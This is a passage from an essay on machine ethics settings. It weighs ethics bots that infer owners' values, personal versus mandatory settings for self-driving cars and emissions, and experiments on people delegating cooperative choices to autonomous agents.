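The player's values consisted of how much it cared about wealth compared with fairness, and *w* was the weight it gave to those values over the social norm. The program knew the formula and had to infer these two numbers from the player's demands. After only a few rounds, an average of 69.2 different combinations fitted the behaviour equally well. Even after ten rounds, the program found a single answer in only 57.4 percent of cases. Asking an average of 1.8 extra questions, about what the player would demand next if an earlier offer had met the opposite response, raised the figure to 83.5 percent. Real owners' values are harder to infer because nobody knows what formula they follow, or whether they follow one at all.

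### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff has a deeper objection to reading people's values from what they buy. Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, sets out Sagoff's view before criticising it. In this view, people pursue what they want for themselves when they act as consumers, but as citizens they judge what is right for the whole community, and others can ask for their reasons and dispute their judgments. Sagoff thinks it is wrong to treat these judgments as one more set of wants, just as it would be wrong to decide whether a defendant is guilty by adding up how much the jurors would enjoy each verdict.

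Sagoff asked his students whether they would visit a ski resort that Disney proposed to build in a near-wilderness part of Sequoia National Park. Many said they would, but when he then asked whether the authorities should allow the resort, almost all said no. A machine could not have inferred this opposition from their holiday bookings alone.

Drivers show a similar split. In *The consumer-citizen duality* (2018), Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee start from earlier evidence that people give more weight to safety, compared with travel time, as citizens than as drivers. They ran four experiments in which people chose between routes in both roles and then explained their choices. Some explanations involve misjudgment, such as a driver's belief that their own risk is below average. Others are coherent, such as the view that the government should make roads safe so that drivers can take the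 fastest route without worrying about accidents.

The same thing could easily happen with emissions, which these experiments didn't cover. According to the European Commission's *Speeding societal vs individual consequences*, drivers experience the advantages of speed themselves, but the environmental effects are noticeable only in aggregate, except perhaps in the fuel they use. Ben could sincerely support a legal cap on emissions and still drive fast until it passed, which is more or less what Sinnott-Armstrong recommends. A bot trained on Ben's purchases and driving would record the fast driving and miss his support for the cap.

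Adding political behaviour to the data is of limited help. The Etzionis' list already includes it, since a gift to the Sierra Club supports campaigns as well as expressing a taste for wilderness. But a donor who drives fast may want rules that bind everybody and see no point in slowing down alone. In that case, her donation is good evidence of how she would vote, but not of how she wants her car to drive today.

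Keat accepts much of Sagoff's case against pricing nature but thinks Sagoff separates the consumer from the citizen in the wrong place. He argues that consumption is also a shared value. Many Americans believe that a good society gives everyone, not only themselves, ample opportunity to consume. If Sagoff had asked his students to consider all the other people who would enjoy the resort, they would have had to weigh nature against consumption as citizens. A person can also be torn privately between a day's skiing and a day in the wilderness. If Keat is right, a bot's designer can't assume that an owner's purchases show selfish preferences and their votes show green ones. An owner may buy recycled paper as a considered moral choice, and may vote for cheap petrol because they want everybody to have it.

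In *Environmental Economics an Epitaph*, in the magazine Resources, Sagoff doubts that satisfying preferences contributes meaningfully to social welfare. In a reply in the same magazine, *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving*, the economist Raymond Kopp traces the dispute to his profession's rejection of paternalism, an objection that could also apply to an ethics bot. If the bot slowed Ben's car because it had inferred that he was greener at heart than his driving suggested, it would be overruling him based on values he might not recognise. He would at least need to be able to see and correct the inference.

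### Watching people or asking them

The Etzionis prefer to rely on behaviour because they distrust what people say about themselves. A man may claim to go to church regularly, but a bot would detect that he often plays golf during the service. They add that attitudes correlate poorly with behaviour and that people struggle to put their preferences into words.

The golfer may be lying, but he may also believe that he ought to be in church and keep failing to go. The Etzionis' case for letting owners bind themselves in advance depends on this second possibility. Someone who wants his car to restrain him when he is angry has a value that his driving contradicts, so a bot that learned only from his driving would learn his road rage.

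Recent experiments give some support to the claim that people describe their preferences badly. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose a lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received the instructions. The copy given the choices correctly predicted 74 percent of the person's choices in 13 new pairs, and the copy given the instructions predicted 71 percent. Two past choices were enough to predict as accurately as the written instructions did. When asked which agent should act for them, people picked the better one no more often than chance, within the margin of error.

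A gap of three points is small, and the lotteries affected only the person choosing. The choices also differed from those an ethics bot would find in someone's receipts, because the experimenters designed them, showed everyone the same options with the odds stated, and made real money depend on the answers. The result therefore supports giving people a few well-chosen concrete options at least as much as it supports studying their purchases.

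General statements of priority are of limited use in predicting what people will choose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) used data from 1,396 people who had said how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. Adding personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of what people in general like improved them by 1.11. Knowing that Anna "cares about the environment" may likewise help little in predicting whether she would accept the 5 extra minutes that the slow style takes compared with the medium one.

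Other researchers try to infer the motives behind behaviour. A student may have a chatbot do her homework although she wants to learn the subject, and an assistant that repeats this pattern works against her. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to avoid this. It groups observations of a person, infers a motive for each group, and combines the motives into more general ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, its conclusions scored 1.17 for depth and 1.30 for accuracy, while an earlier system's scored −0.37 and 1.72. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this a real loss of accuracy. For an ethics bot it might be, because a wrong explanation of why someone bought a Prius is worse than no explanation, even if it is deep.

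*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a machine can infer a person's values. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with an AI companion for about a month. A language model then used the chats to predict their answers to a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 basic values, including care for nature. On a scale of 1 to 6, it predicted the exact answer 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point 63.6 percent of the time. Coming within one point is fairly easy, because a program that always answered 4 would be that close to three of the six possible answers. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 75 percent preferred the one based on their own answers to the one based on the chats.

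The model did slightly better than average on caring for nature, but it still made mistakes. It gave one man 2 out of 6, although he had given himself 6, and he was surprised that it hadn't inferred this from what he said about meditation. It also gave a 2 to a woman who had given herself 5. She thought this was fair in a way, since she cared for nature a lot but wasn't doing much about it. The Etzionis would presumably agree with the model's score. But if she bought a self-driving car, she might welcome one that acted on her concern for nature.

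The model also tended to treat silence about a value as indifference to it. It gave one participant a low score for valuing a secure and stable country because the subject had never come up, and its fluent explanation half persuaded him that the score was right. Missing evidence should usually count for very little. In the first Prius calculation, learning that an owner has not bought a Prius lowers the probability that they are green only from 0.30 to 0.27.

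AI agents already combine preferences that people state with preferences inferred from their behaviour, according to the survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026). Some of the newest work relies mainly on asking people. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds its profiles from a standard values questionnaire and selects the values relevant to each request. *VISTA* (2026) infers a person's values from a few survey answers and decides which questions to ask and when to stop.

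For the 20 km trip, two questions would be enough. Would you give up 3 minutes to save 0.5 kg of CO2? Would you give up another 5 minutes to save a further 0.3 kg? Some owners will overstate how much time they would give up, but they will notice when they start arriving 8 minutes later, and they can change the setting.

### Who else sees the profile

Two questions also reveal far less than an ethics bot would need to know. The Etzionis acknowledge the privacy problem and expect owners to want encryption, as well as laws that treat reading someone's ethics bot without permission like reading their medical records. Nobody would have to use an ethics bot. They also argue that people have little privacy left to lose, because data brokers already hold files on most Americans, with up to 1,500 items per person. If companies can use this information to sell things, people may as well use their own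 data to guide their machines.

This underestimates what the bot would add. A value profile records what a person cares about, which is more useful to anyone who wants to sell them something or win their vote than a broker's record that they own a Prius. Such profiles are becoming easier to make. *Value Faces* (2026) notes that platforms have long analysed people's messages and activity for purposes such as targeting advertisements, and that language models can now interpret many kinds of everyday data without special training. The system it describes uses this ability to help users, by showing them which values they display in different relationships.

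Participants in the chat study cared a lot about who would hold the results. Seventy percent said they had not felt uneasy seeing an AI analyse their conversations, but 17 of the 20 worried about companies building value profiles. The chats also revealed information about people who had not agreed to take part, including one participant's mother, whose politics came up, and another's roommate. An ethics bot that reads an owner's messages would also learn about the owner's family, and a thermostat's motion sensor registers guests as well as residents.

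A bot could keep the profile on the owner's device and send the car only an instruction, such as to drive slowly. The manufacturer could still see that Anna's car always drives slowly, but it would have to guess whether she wanted to protect the climate or save petrol.

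## Should all machines follow one setting, or each its owner's?

Even a bot that identified Anna's and Ben's values without error would not settle their disagreement, because Ben would still have to justify letting his values govern exhaust that affects everyone. A personal setting lets each owner choose the rule their machine follows in moral choices, while a mandatory setting applies the same rule to every machine of a kind. Ethicists developed the arguments about these settings using the case of a self-driving car that cannot avoid hitting somebody, and only some of those arguments apply to emissions.

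### Why selfish settings hurt the people who choose them

In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for a mandatory setting. Personal settings respect each owner's moral views, and they spare governments and car companies a decision that neither has much moral authority to make. But Gogoll and Müller predict that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

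In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper, Pan (2022) outlines an example with three people in two cars that are about to collide. Two of the people travel together and one travels alone, and each is equally likely to be the one alone. One car, picked at random, must sacrifice either its own occupants or the other car's. If every car protects its own occupants, two people die when the car carrying one has to choose, and one dies when the car carrying two has to choose, for an average of 1.5 deaths. If every car minimises deaths, one person dies whichever car has to choose.

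The table shows the risk of death for one of the three, Johanna, depending on her setting and everyone else's.

| | Others' cars minimise deaths | Others' cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna's car protects her | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Johanna is safest when she alone is selfish, because she then dies only if she is travelling alone and the other car has to choose. Switching to the selfish setting lowers her risk by 1/6 in either column. The other two can reason the same way, and once all three choose the selfish setting, each faces a risk of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

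Bracanović reports in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that Gogoll and Müller expect even well-meaning owners to choose the selfish setting once they realise that others are taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller propose a government standard that requires manufacturers to follow a single rule, to minimise the harm to everyone affected. They think the standard is in everyone's considered interest, including that of people who would have chosen the selfish setting.

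The example depends on nobody knowing which seat they will occupy. A commuter who always travels alone would die in every such collision under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if all cars were selfish. The mandate makes that person worse off, even though it saves lives overall. So a common rule serves everyone only if people's situations are similar enough, or change often enough, for the risks to even out.

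### Ten cars in a courtyard

The same structure can appear without a crash. Suppose ten neighbours keep self-driving petrol cars in a shared courtyard. On winter mornings a car on the comfort setting runs its engine to warm the cabin before its owner comes down, while a car on the eco setting leaves the engine off. Eco costs its owner 3 units of comfort, and the cleaner air is worth 1 unit to each of the ten neighbours, including the owner. (The figures are invented.)

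If *k* of the other nine owners choose eco, an owner gets *k* by choosing comfort and *k* + 1 − 3 = *k* − 2 by choosing eco.

| Other owners on eco | Result of choosing comfort | Result of choosing eco |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 7 |

Choosing comfort always gives an individual 2 more than choosing eco. But if all ten choose comfort, each gets 0, and if all ten choose eco, each gets 7. A rule requiring eco would make all ten better off, including those who would otherwise have chosen comfort.

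Gogoll and Müller conclude that only state regulation can produce the cooperative result. For ten neighbours this seems too strong. They could program their cars to use eco only if all ten owners have signed up, and comfort otherwise. Any owner who refused would then get 0 instead of 7. Such an agreement is easier for self-driving cars than for people, because software can check the other cars' settings every morning. Among a million strangers it would fail, because a single refusal would cancel it, so the case for a law is much stronger there.

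### When owners value clean air differently

So far the ten owners have cared only about their own costs and benefits. Now let *w* be the weight an owner gives to a neighbour's benefit, compared with an equal benefit to themselves. By the owner's own lights, switching from comfort to eco is worth

1 − 3 + 9*w* = 9*w* − 2

This is positive if *w* is greater than 2/9, or about 0.22. If Anna values a neighbour's clean air a quarter as much as her own, she chooses eco without being required to. Ten owners like her would reach the cooperative result with personal settings, so a mandate would change nothing.

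The formula doesn't contain *k*, so Anna's choice doesn't depend on what the others do. She still prefers eco when all nine of her neighbours have chosen comfort, even though she then sits in a cold car and breathes their exhaust. Gogoll and Müller's prediction that well-meaning owners will give up must rest on something the formula leaves out, such as resentment at being exploited. The prediction is a plausible guess, but it doesn't follow from the prisoner's dilemma.

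Mandates work less well for an owner at the other extreme. Suppose Ben sees no benefit in the cleaner air. As he sees it, a rule requiring eco leaves him 3 worse off. In general, an owner who gets a benefit *b* from each car on eco nets 10*b* − 3 under the mandate, and so gains only if *b* is more than 0.3.

Whether the rule is good for Ben depends on why he sees no benefit in it. If he wrongly believes that exhaust is harmless, his lungs benefit as much as anyone else's, and Gogoll and Müller can fairly say that the rule serves his considered interest. If he is away on most winter mornings, he does lose. If he knows exactly what exhaust does to him and still thinks a warm car is worth it, he disagrees with his neighbours about what matters, and calling the rule good for him would mean judging his life by their values.

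One objector doesn't make the rule a bad one. Ben's nine neighbours gain 7 each and he loses 3, for a total gain of 60. The total is positive even if six of the ten are like Ben, since four gains of 7 outweigh six losses of 3, but those six would vote the rule down. Arguments from total benefit and from consent give the same answer when owners are alike. In Gogoll and Müller's version everyone wants to stay alive, so it is easy to miss that the two arguments are different.

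The neighbours could also pay Ben to switch to eco. The switch is worth 1 to each of the nine, so if each paid him 0.4, he would receive 3.6, more than the 3 it costs him, and everyone would be better off. But any owner could then claim to share Ben's values in order to get paid. An ethics bot might expose some of these impostors, but it would also misjudge some honest owners because of the errors in inferring values from behaviour.

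So the prisoner's dilemma argument still works when owners differ in how much they care about others, as long as each gains enough from the common rule. It fails for an owner who puts little or no value on what the rule protects. To bind that owner, the neighbours need a different argument, such as Mill's, that the exhaust harms other people whether or not its producer minds breathing it. That may well be a good argument, but it requires Ben to make a sacrifice, whereas Gogoll and Müller promised him a gain.

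### From the courtyard to the climate

The argument is weaker still for carbon dioxide, because most of the people it harms do not choose the settings. Suppose only two of the ten people in the example own cars, and the other eight live abroad. If both owners choose eco, each gets 2 and gives up 3, for a net loss of 1, while the eight foreigners gain 2 each. The rule still produces a net gain of 14 overall, but owners acting in their own interest would have no reason to adopt it, even if they could perfectly enforce it on each other.

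In a crash, the owner of one car today may be the person in front of another car tomorrow. Pan's outline of the argument lists this among the features that the game has to capture. Emissions lack this feature to the extent that drivers in rich countries cause the harm and poor or unborn people suffer it. Local pollution is closer to the crash case, because most people who drive through a town also breathe its air.

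A rule must also first do more good than it costs. The courtyard example was built to pass this test, since each eco setting costs 3 units and does 10 units of good. A rule requiring medium instead of fast on the 20 km trip fails it, because it would cost Ben a dollar's worth of time to prevent 9 cents of damage. The trip isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because the world would be slightly poorer if everyone cooperated, unless a tonne of CO2 does far more damage than the estimated $185.

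The case for a common rule is better for charging and idling than for speed, although people notice speed most. If an electric car will sit in a garage until morning, charging it when electricity is cleaner hardly inconveniences the owner. Switching off an engine at a long red light is also little trouble.

### The machine as a moral proxy

Some philosophers start with the owner's values. In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar (2015) argues that machines are not morally neutral and deserve moral scrutiny along with their designers and users. He holds that a device whose setting answers a moral question acts on behalf of whoever chose the setting. He compares the device to a person who makes medical decisions for a patient and ought to carry out the patient's wishes. His main example is an implanted defibrillator, which may keep shocking the heart of a dying patient who would rather have it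 switched off.

In Millar's driving example, Steve's car is approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of it. The car can kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. If engineers at Google have programmed it always to protect Steve, the car acts as Google's proxy. Steve may believe he should risk his life for a child, but the car would override him. Millar considers this paternalistic even if the engineers guessed Steve's wishes correctly, because they left him out of a decision about his own life. He thinks designers should offer the choice and explain its moral consequences.

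He chooses Steve over Google because Steve, unlike the company, has his life directly at stake. But the child's life is also at stake, and the child has no say. The comparison with medicine is weakest here, because a patient who has a defibrillator switched off risks mainly their own life, whereas an owner who picks the selfish setting puts the risk on somebody else.

For emissions, the argument therefore supports Anna more than Ben. She wants to give up 8 minutes of her time to benefit other people. A mandatory medium speed for every car would stop her, and the manufacturer or the state would decide how generous she may be with her time. Ben can say that his minutes are his own too, but his setting's emissions also affect other people. Millar's view gives a good reason to let owners do more than a common rule requires, but a much weaker reason to let them do less.

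It also counts against setting defaults without asking the owner. If Ben has never opened the menu, his car acts on the manufacturer's behalf.

### The Ethical Knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a device that would put Millar's idea into practice. In its simple form it has three settings. On "altruistic" the car sacrifices its passengers to save others, on "egoistic" it sacrifices others to save its passengers, and on "impartial" it counts all lives equally and usually minimises deaths. A passenger could change the setting before each trip, for example when there is a child on board. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019), a review of ways to make connected devices behave ethically, treats such settings as a separate category, so the idea could apply beyond cars.

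They are trying to avoid two bad outcomes. If the law imposed an impartial setting, many people might refuse to use self-driving cars and lose the safety benefits. If manufacturers chose the setting, competition for buyers would push them to protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Surveys support the first worry, though participants in Krügel's representative survey in Germany were willing to take some risk for other road users. The first worry also applies to emissions. If self-driving cars had to drive slowly and ordinary ones did not, Ben might keep driving his old car, just as fast and perhaps less efficiently.

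In real traffic a car has only the probabilities of a death to work with, so the full version of the knob turns continuously. Its position *x*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the passenger's life, and the weight on a third party's life is 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each person's weight by the probability that a manoeuvre kills them. This gives an expected disutility, which is the badness of an outcome adjusted for its likelihood, and the car chooses the manoeuvre with the lower expected disutility.

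At *x* = 0.6, the passenger's weight is 0.6 and the third party's is 0.4, so the passenger values their own life 1.5 times as much as the third party's. Suppose swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The car chooses the lower score and swerves, even though its passenger has chosen a mildly selfish setting.

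| Passenger's weight | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Pedestrian's risk if it goes straight | Disutility of swerving | Disutility of going straight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Goes straight |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.095 | 0.05 | Goes straight |

The second and third rows describe the same accident, and only the knob setting changes the result. When more people are involved, the car multiplies each group's disutility by the number of people in it. With the disutilities from the first row, four passengers give a total of 1.2 and two pedestrians give 0.72, so the car goes straight.

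The last row worries Contissa and colleagues. At 0.95, the passenger counts as 19 pedestrians, and the car goes straight, killing a pedestrian for certain, to spare its passenger a 10 percent risk. They doubt that this would be lawful and want each legal system to decide how much selfishness to accept. A cap on the knob would set that limit. With a hypothetical cap of 0.8, swerving would score 0.08 and going straight 0.20, so the car would swerve. The cap would be a minimum standard, since passengers could still turn the knob as far towards altruism as they liked.

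The formula also applies to Ben's car, where it compares the value of his time with the damage from his exhaust. At equal weights, a dollar of his time outweighs 9 cents of damage, so the car drives fast. It would switch to medium only if he weighed strangers' losses almost eleven times as heavily as his own. An impartial machine and a selfish one would both drive fast on this trip, so on these figures a cap on selfishness would not slow him down.

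Anna could still choose a slower style without caring that much more about strangers than about herself, because she may think a tonne does much more than $185 of damage, as Broome suspects. There is little dispute about how bad a death in a collision is, so one knob can express most of the disagreement. But people disagree about both how much harm emissions do and how much to care about it, and a single knob mixes the two. Society could set an official cost per tonne and leave the weight to the owner, so that people could at least see which of the two they were arguing about.

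### Who pays for a selfish setting

Contissa and colleagues' main argument for the knob is legal. A driver who stays on course and hits a pedestrian to save their own life can often plead necessity. This defence excuses harm done to escape a serious danger, as long as the person did not cause the danger and could not otherwise avoid it, and the harm is in proportion to it. A programmer who makes the same choice for the car is in no danger, so many legal systems may not excuse them. Contissa and colleagues think no legal system could justify programming a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger.

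The knob gives the choice back to a person whose life is at risk, so the defence may apply again. But if the passenger is safe either way and the car can hit one bystander or several, the knob has no effect and the car should hit one. A human driver might be excused for not swerving, on the ground that killing is worse than letting die. For someone who sets a rule in advance, however, either course is an equally deliberate choice, so the distinction no longer applies.

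A passenger who escapes punishment might still owe compensation, and insurers would probably charge more for a selfish setting because it puts third parties at greater risk. Contissa and colleagues imagine a passenger who values their own life at 99 times a stranger's. The car would kill a pedestrian rather than swerve, although swerving would have a 98 percent chance of killing nobody and a 2 percent chance of killing the passenger. The researchers question whether necessity could excuse killing someone to avoid such a remote danger, and they think the setting should at least raise the premium or limit the cover.

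Little of this helps with exhaust. Ben is in no danger when he drives fast, so he can't plead necessity. He hardly needs to, since nobody can trace an injury to his half kilogram of emissions and sue him. His insurer therefore expects no claims and has no reason to charge him more. A carbon tax would have to charge him for emissions as premiums charge him for crash risk, adding about 9 cents to his trip.

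Liability does carry over when a setting breaks an existing rule. Contissa and colleagues agree with the philosopher Patrick Lin that if a knob permits an illegal choice, its manufacturer is liable along with the passenger. By the same reasoning, Tesla would share responsibility for Fred Lambert's speeding ticket, because it offered the profile he had picked. A manufacturer that had to pay part of every such fine would probably stop offering profiles that lead to them.

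### Objections to letting owners choose

Lin called adjustable ethics settings a terrible idea in the title of a 2014 article. The point about liability shows why letting customers choose the setting doesn't relieve the manufacturer of the moral problem. The company still decides which settings to offer, how far they range and which is the default. The same is true of driving styles. If the company offers no slow option, Anna cannot choose it, and the company has decided the question without mentioning the environment.

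Bracanović adds that owners may have worse motives than selfishness. A setting could reflect their attitudes to other people's race, sex or age, and he finds that as unacceptable as a setting that always favours the owner. This objection mostly doesn't apply to carbon dioxide, because a bigoted owner can't direct emissions at particular people.

Etzioni and Etzioni have a more practical objection. They note that some customisation already works, such as Tesla's setting for the distance to the car in front. But they cite evidence that people stop deciding when they face more than a few choices, so menus cannot cover most of the information a machine needs. A single setting avoids this problem better than a long menu, but the problem returns if every appliance has its own. An owner could instead state once how much money avoiding a kilogram of CO2 is worth to them, and the car, the thermostat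 and the charger could all apply that figure. This would be crude, and people whose values can't be measured on one scale would dislike it, but owners would have to answer only one question.

A mandatory setting avoids the long menu, but someone has to choose the rule. Gogoll and Müller propose minimising harm. Contissa and colleagues discuss an alternative, based on the political philosopher John Rawls, that protects whoever stands to lose most. Suppose a car has a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian if it goes straight, and a 0.6 chance of killing each of three others if it swerves. Under the first rule it goes straight, because 0.9 expected deaths are fewer than 1.8. Under the second it swerves, because no individual then faces a risk above 0.6. Contissa and colleagues find the second result odd, because a person who didn't know which of the four they would be would face a 22.5 percent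 risk if the car went straight and 45 percent if it swerved.

A rule that minimises total losses lets Ben keep his 3 minutes, but one that gives priority to the worst-off might not, because the people who lose most from a warmer climate are generally much poorer than he is. A legislature that mandated "the ethical setting" would still have to choose between these rules, and its citizens disagree about the rules just as they disagree about exhaust.

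### Could a machine have no setting?

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings and wants cars to have no rule for choosing one life over another. He draws on both utilitarianism and its rival, deontology, which holds that some ways of treating people are wrong even when the results are good.

Bracanović argues that personal settings would let selfish owners use strangers merely as means to their own survival and would raise the number of deaths. He also objects to mandatory settings, because the state would be using people in the same way and taking a moral decision out of the citizen's hands. He compares the mandatory setting to the philosopher John Harris's survival lottery, a thought experiment in which a computer picks a healthy person at random and doctors kill them so that their organs can save several others. The lottery would save lives, but most people find it horrifying.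 Bracanović expects that cars programmed to sacrifice whoever is outnumbered would cause enough fear to worry a utilitarian too.

He admits that a mandatory setting would prevent more deaths than having none, but he would forgo it even if it could prevent the last fifth of road deaths. The comparison with the lottery may not justify accepting so many deaths, because the lottery takes someone who was in no danger, while a car that must crash already endangers everyone around it. He also doesn't think a vote would settle the matter, since a majority can be wrong about ethics. People who think a few years of safer roads would probably end the fear of such cars will prefer Gogoll and Müller's rule.

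Another option is to leave the decision to chance. The Etzionis would let the car choose at random who is harmed in the very rare crashes that neither law nor an ethics bot covers, and would compensate the victims through no-fault insurance. Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, considers randomising as a compromise between sacrificing the passenger and always protecting them. People who won't buy a car that is certain to sacrifice them might accept one that gives them a chance of being spared.

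None of this transfers well to emissions. A car can do without a rule about whose life to prefer because it will almost never need one, but it has to drive the 20 km trip at some speed. If neither the owner nor the law sets that speed, the manufacturer does. Choosing at random between the fast and slow styles would be pointless, because the car would average 24 minutes and 2.6 kg of CO2, while the medium style takes 23 minutes and emits 2.5 kg.

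The moral objections to a mandatory setting are weaker here too. A rule about driving style takes some of the owner's time, but it doesn't sacrifice anyone's life or single out a victim. The state would still be overriding Ben's judgment, as it does whenever it sets a speed limit.

A rule about emissions can also be looser than a rule about crashes, because the climate responds to total emissions and not to any one trip. Suppose the law required cars to average 2.5 kg a trip over the year. Ben could meet the requirement exactly by driving fast on three trips out of every eight and slowly on the other five. His trips would average 25 minutes, compared with 23 if he always used the medium style, but he could drive fast on mornings when he was late.

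## How do people set machines when their comfort costs the environment?

The courtyard example assumed that an owner who likes a warm car will set it to warm itself up. In experiments on similar situations, people's choices depended partly on when they had to make them. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, ran five online experiments with 1,225 people. Most of the experiments were about air conditioning in a stationary car.

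Participants were in groups of four. When their simulated cars stopped, each person either ran the air conditioning, which was more comfortable, or left it off, which was better for the environment. The payoffs made this a prisoner's dilemma, as in the courtyard. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, the 96 American participants in the first experiment faced this choice ten times, deciding simultaneously and without communicating. Half decided at each stop, as drivers do. The other half programmed an autonomous car in advance and left the air conditioning off significantly more often.

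Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, describes what each of the five experiments added.

| Experiment | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programming a car compared with driving it | People cooperated more when programming, whatever their social values |
| 2 | The reason for the difference | Programming made selfish short-term rewards less prominent, which increased cooperation |
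| 3 | Letting people reprogram the car during the game | The effect remained |
| 4 | Cooperative and competitive counterparts | People adjusted their programs to how the others behaved |
| 5 | An abstract dilemma without cars | The effect remained |

In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch explains that the researchers had instead expected people to be more selfish when something else acted for them, based on earlier work on human intermediaries.

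### Why choosing early might help

De Melo and colleagues think that a driver at a red light notices the heat, while somebody programming a car for the whole week thinks more about what the setting does overall. The courtyard formula can express this if the 3 units of comfort that eco costs are multiplied by *s*, which is how strongly the owner's own comfort counts at the moment of choosing. With *w* again as the weight on a neighbour's benefit, eco is then worth

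1 + 9*w* − 3*s*

Suppose *s* is 1 for someone already shivering in the car and 0.7 for someone choosing the day before (both values are invented). The first person chooses eco only if *w* is above 0.22, and the second only if it is above 0.12. An owner with a *w* of 0.15 would therefore choose comfort in the car but eco the day before, even though they care about the neighbours equally both times.

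On this account, choosing early should make the most difference to people who care about cleaner air more than Ben but less than Anna. Timing doesn't change what either of them chooses: Anna, with a *w* of 0.25, chooses eco, and Ben, who cares nothing for cleaner air, chooses comfort. The first experiment didn't show this pattern, since programming had a similar effect wherever people placed themselves between selfish and selfless. But with about 48 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have been too small to detect it.

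Planning ahead, rather than the machine itself, may be what makes people behave more fairly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes another experiment by de Melo, in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through machines. They behaved just as fairly when they only had to say beforehand what they would do in each possible situation, with no mention of programming anything. If planning ahead is the cause, a manufacturer could get much of the benefit by asking new owners about air conditioning when they collect the car, before they have sat in it on a hot day.

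Players in the online game weren't hot, so giving up comfort meant only accepting a smaller payoff. Real heat would make drivers more selfish at the red light, which could widen the gap, but it would also give people who had programmed their cars a stronger reason to override them. The third experiment allowed reprogramming, but without physical discomfort to prompt it. The game also made everyone choose, whereas most owners leave the default alone. A selfish choice harmed the other three players, who could retaliate at the next stop, but most people harmed by carbon dioxide can't retaliate.

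### The collective-risk dilemma

Fernández Domingos and colleagues used the collective-risk dilemma, a game designed with climate action in mind. A group must jointly pay enough to avert a disaster, but each player can hope that the others will pay. Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 by the end, the players keep the money they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90 percent chance that they all lose it.

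A fair share is 2 units a round, or 20 over the whole game, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody pays, each player has a 10 percent chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average. A player does best by paying nothing while the other five pay 24 each, which leaves that player with 40 and the others with 16.

Unlike in the courtyard, paying can be the selfish choice. If the other five players have paid 100 between them, the sixth can pay the missing 20 and keep 20 for certain, or pay nothing and expect to keep 4 on average. The fund has a threshold, like the butcher's crate in Kagan's example, so a player who sees that the group is just short of it knows that their contribution matters. Players have more trouble working out who will pay and when.

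In one version of the experiment, six people played directly. In another, each person picked one of five ready-made agents, labelled only with letters, to play for them. Three agents paid a fixed amount each round, either 0, 2 or 4. A "compensator" paid only when the other players had given 10 or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocator" only when they had given 10 or more. In a third version, people customised an agent by choosing its opening payment, a threshold, and what it would pay when the others gave above, below or exactly the threshold. Nobody could change an agent once the game had begun. In the last version, three people played with three agents taken from groups that had succeeded.

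| Players | Groups | Groups that reached the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 | 66.7% |
| Six ready-made agents | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| Six customised agents | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 | 68.8% |

This seemingly large gap comes from a small number of groups. One more failure among the customised groups would have lowered their success rate to 75 percent. Together, the two kinds of all-agent group succeeded 20 times out of 23, against 8 out of 12 for people. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives about a 20 percent chance of a gap at least this big if delegation makes no difference. The experiment is weak evidence that delegation works, but it is a reason to investigate further.

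The instructions people gave their agents are more informative, since 48 people customised one. Only four (8.3 percent) made an agent that never paid. Another 31.3 percent had it pay 2 every round, and 41 percent had it make up for what others failed to give. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment device, because its owner can't stop paying halfway through out of temptation or anger at a free rider.

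The players' earnings varied more in every version with agents. A group can succeed and still be very unequal. If three agents always pay 4 and three always pay 0, the fund reaches exactly 120 after ten rounds. The group averts the disaster, but three owners each keep all 40 units and the other three have nothing left. An experiment that reports only success rates would count this as a good result despite the inequality.

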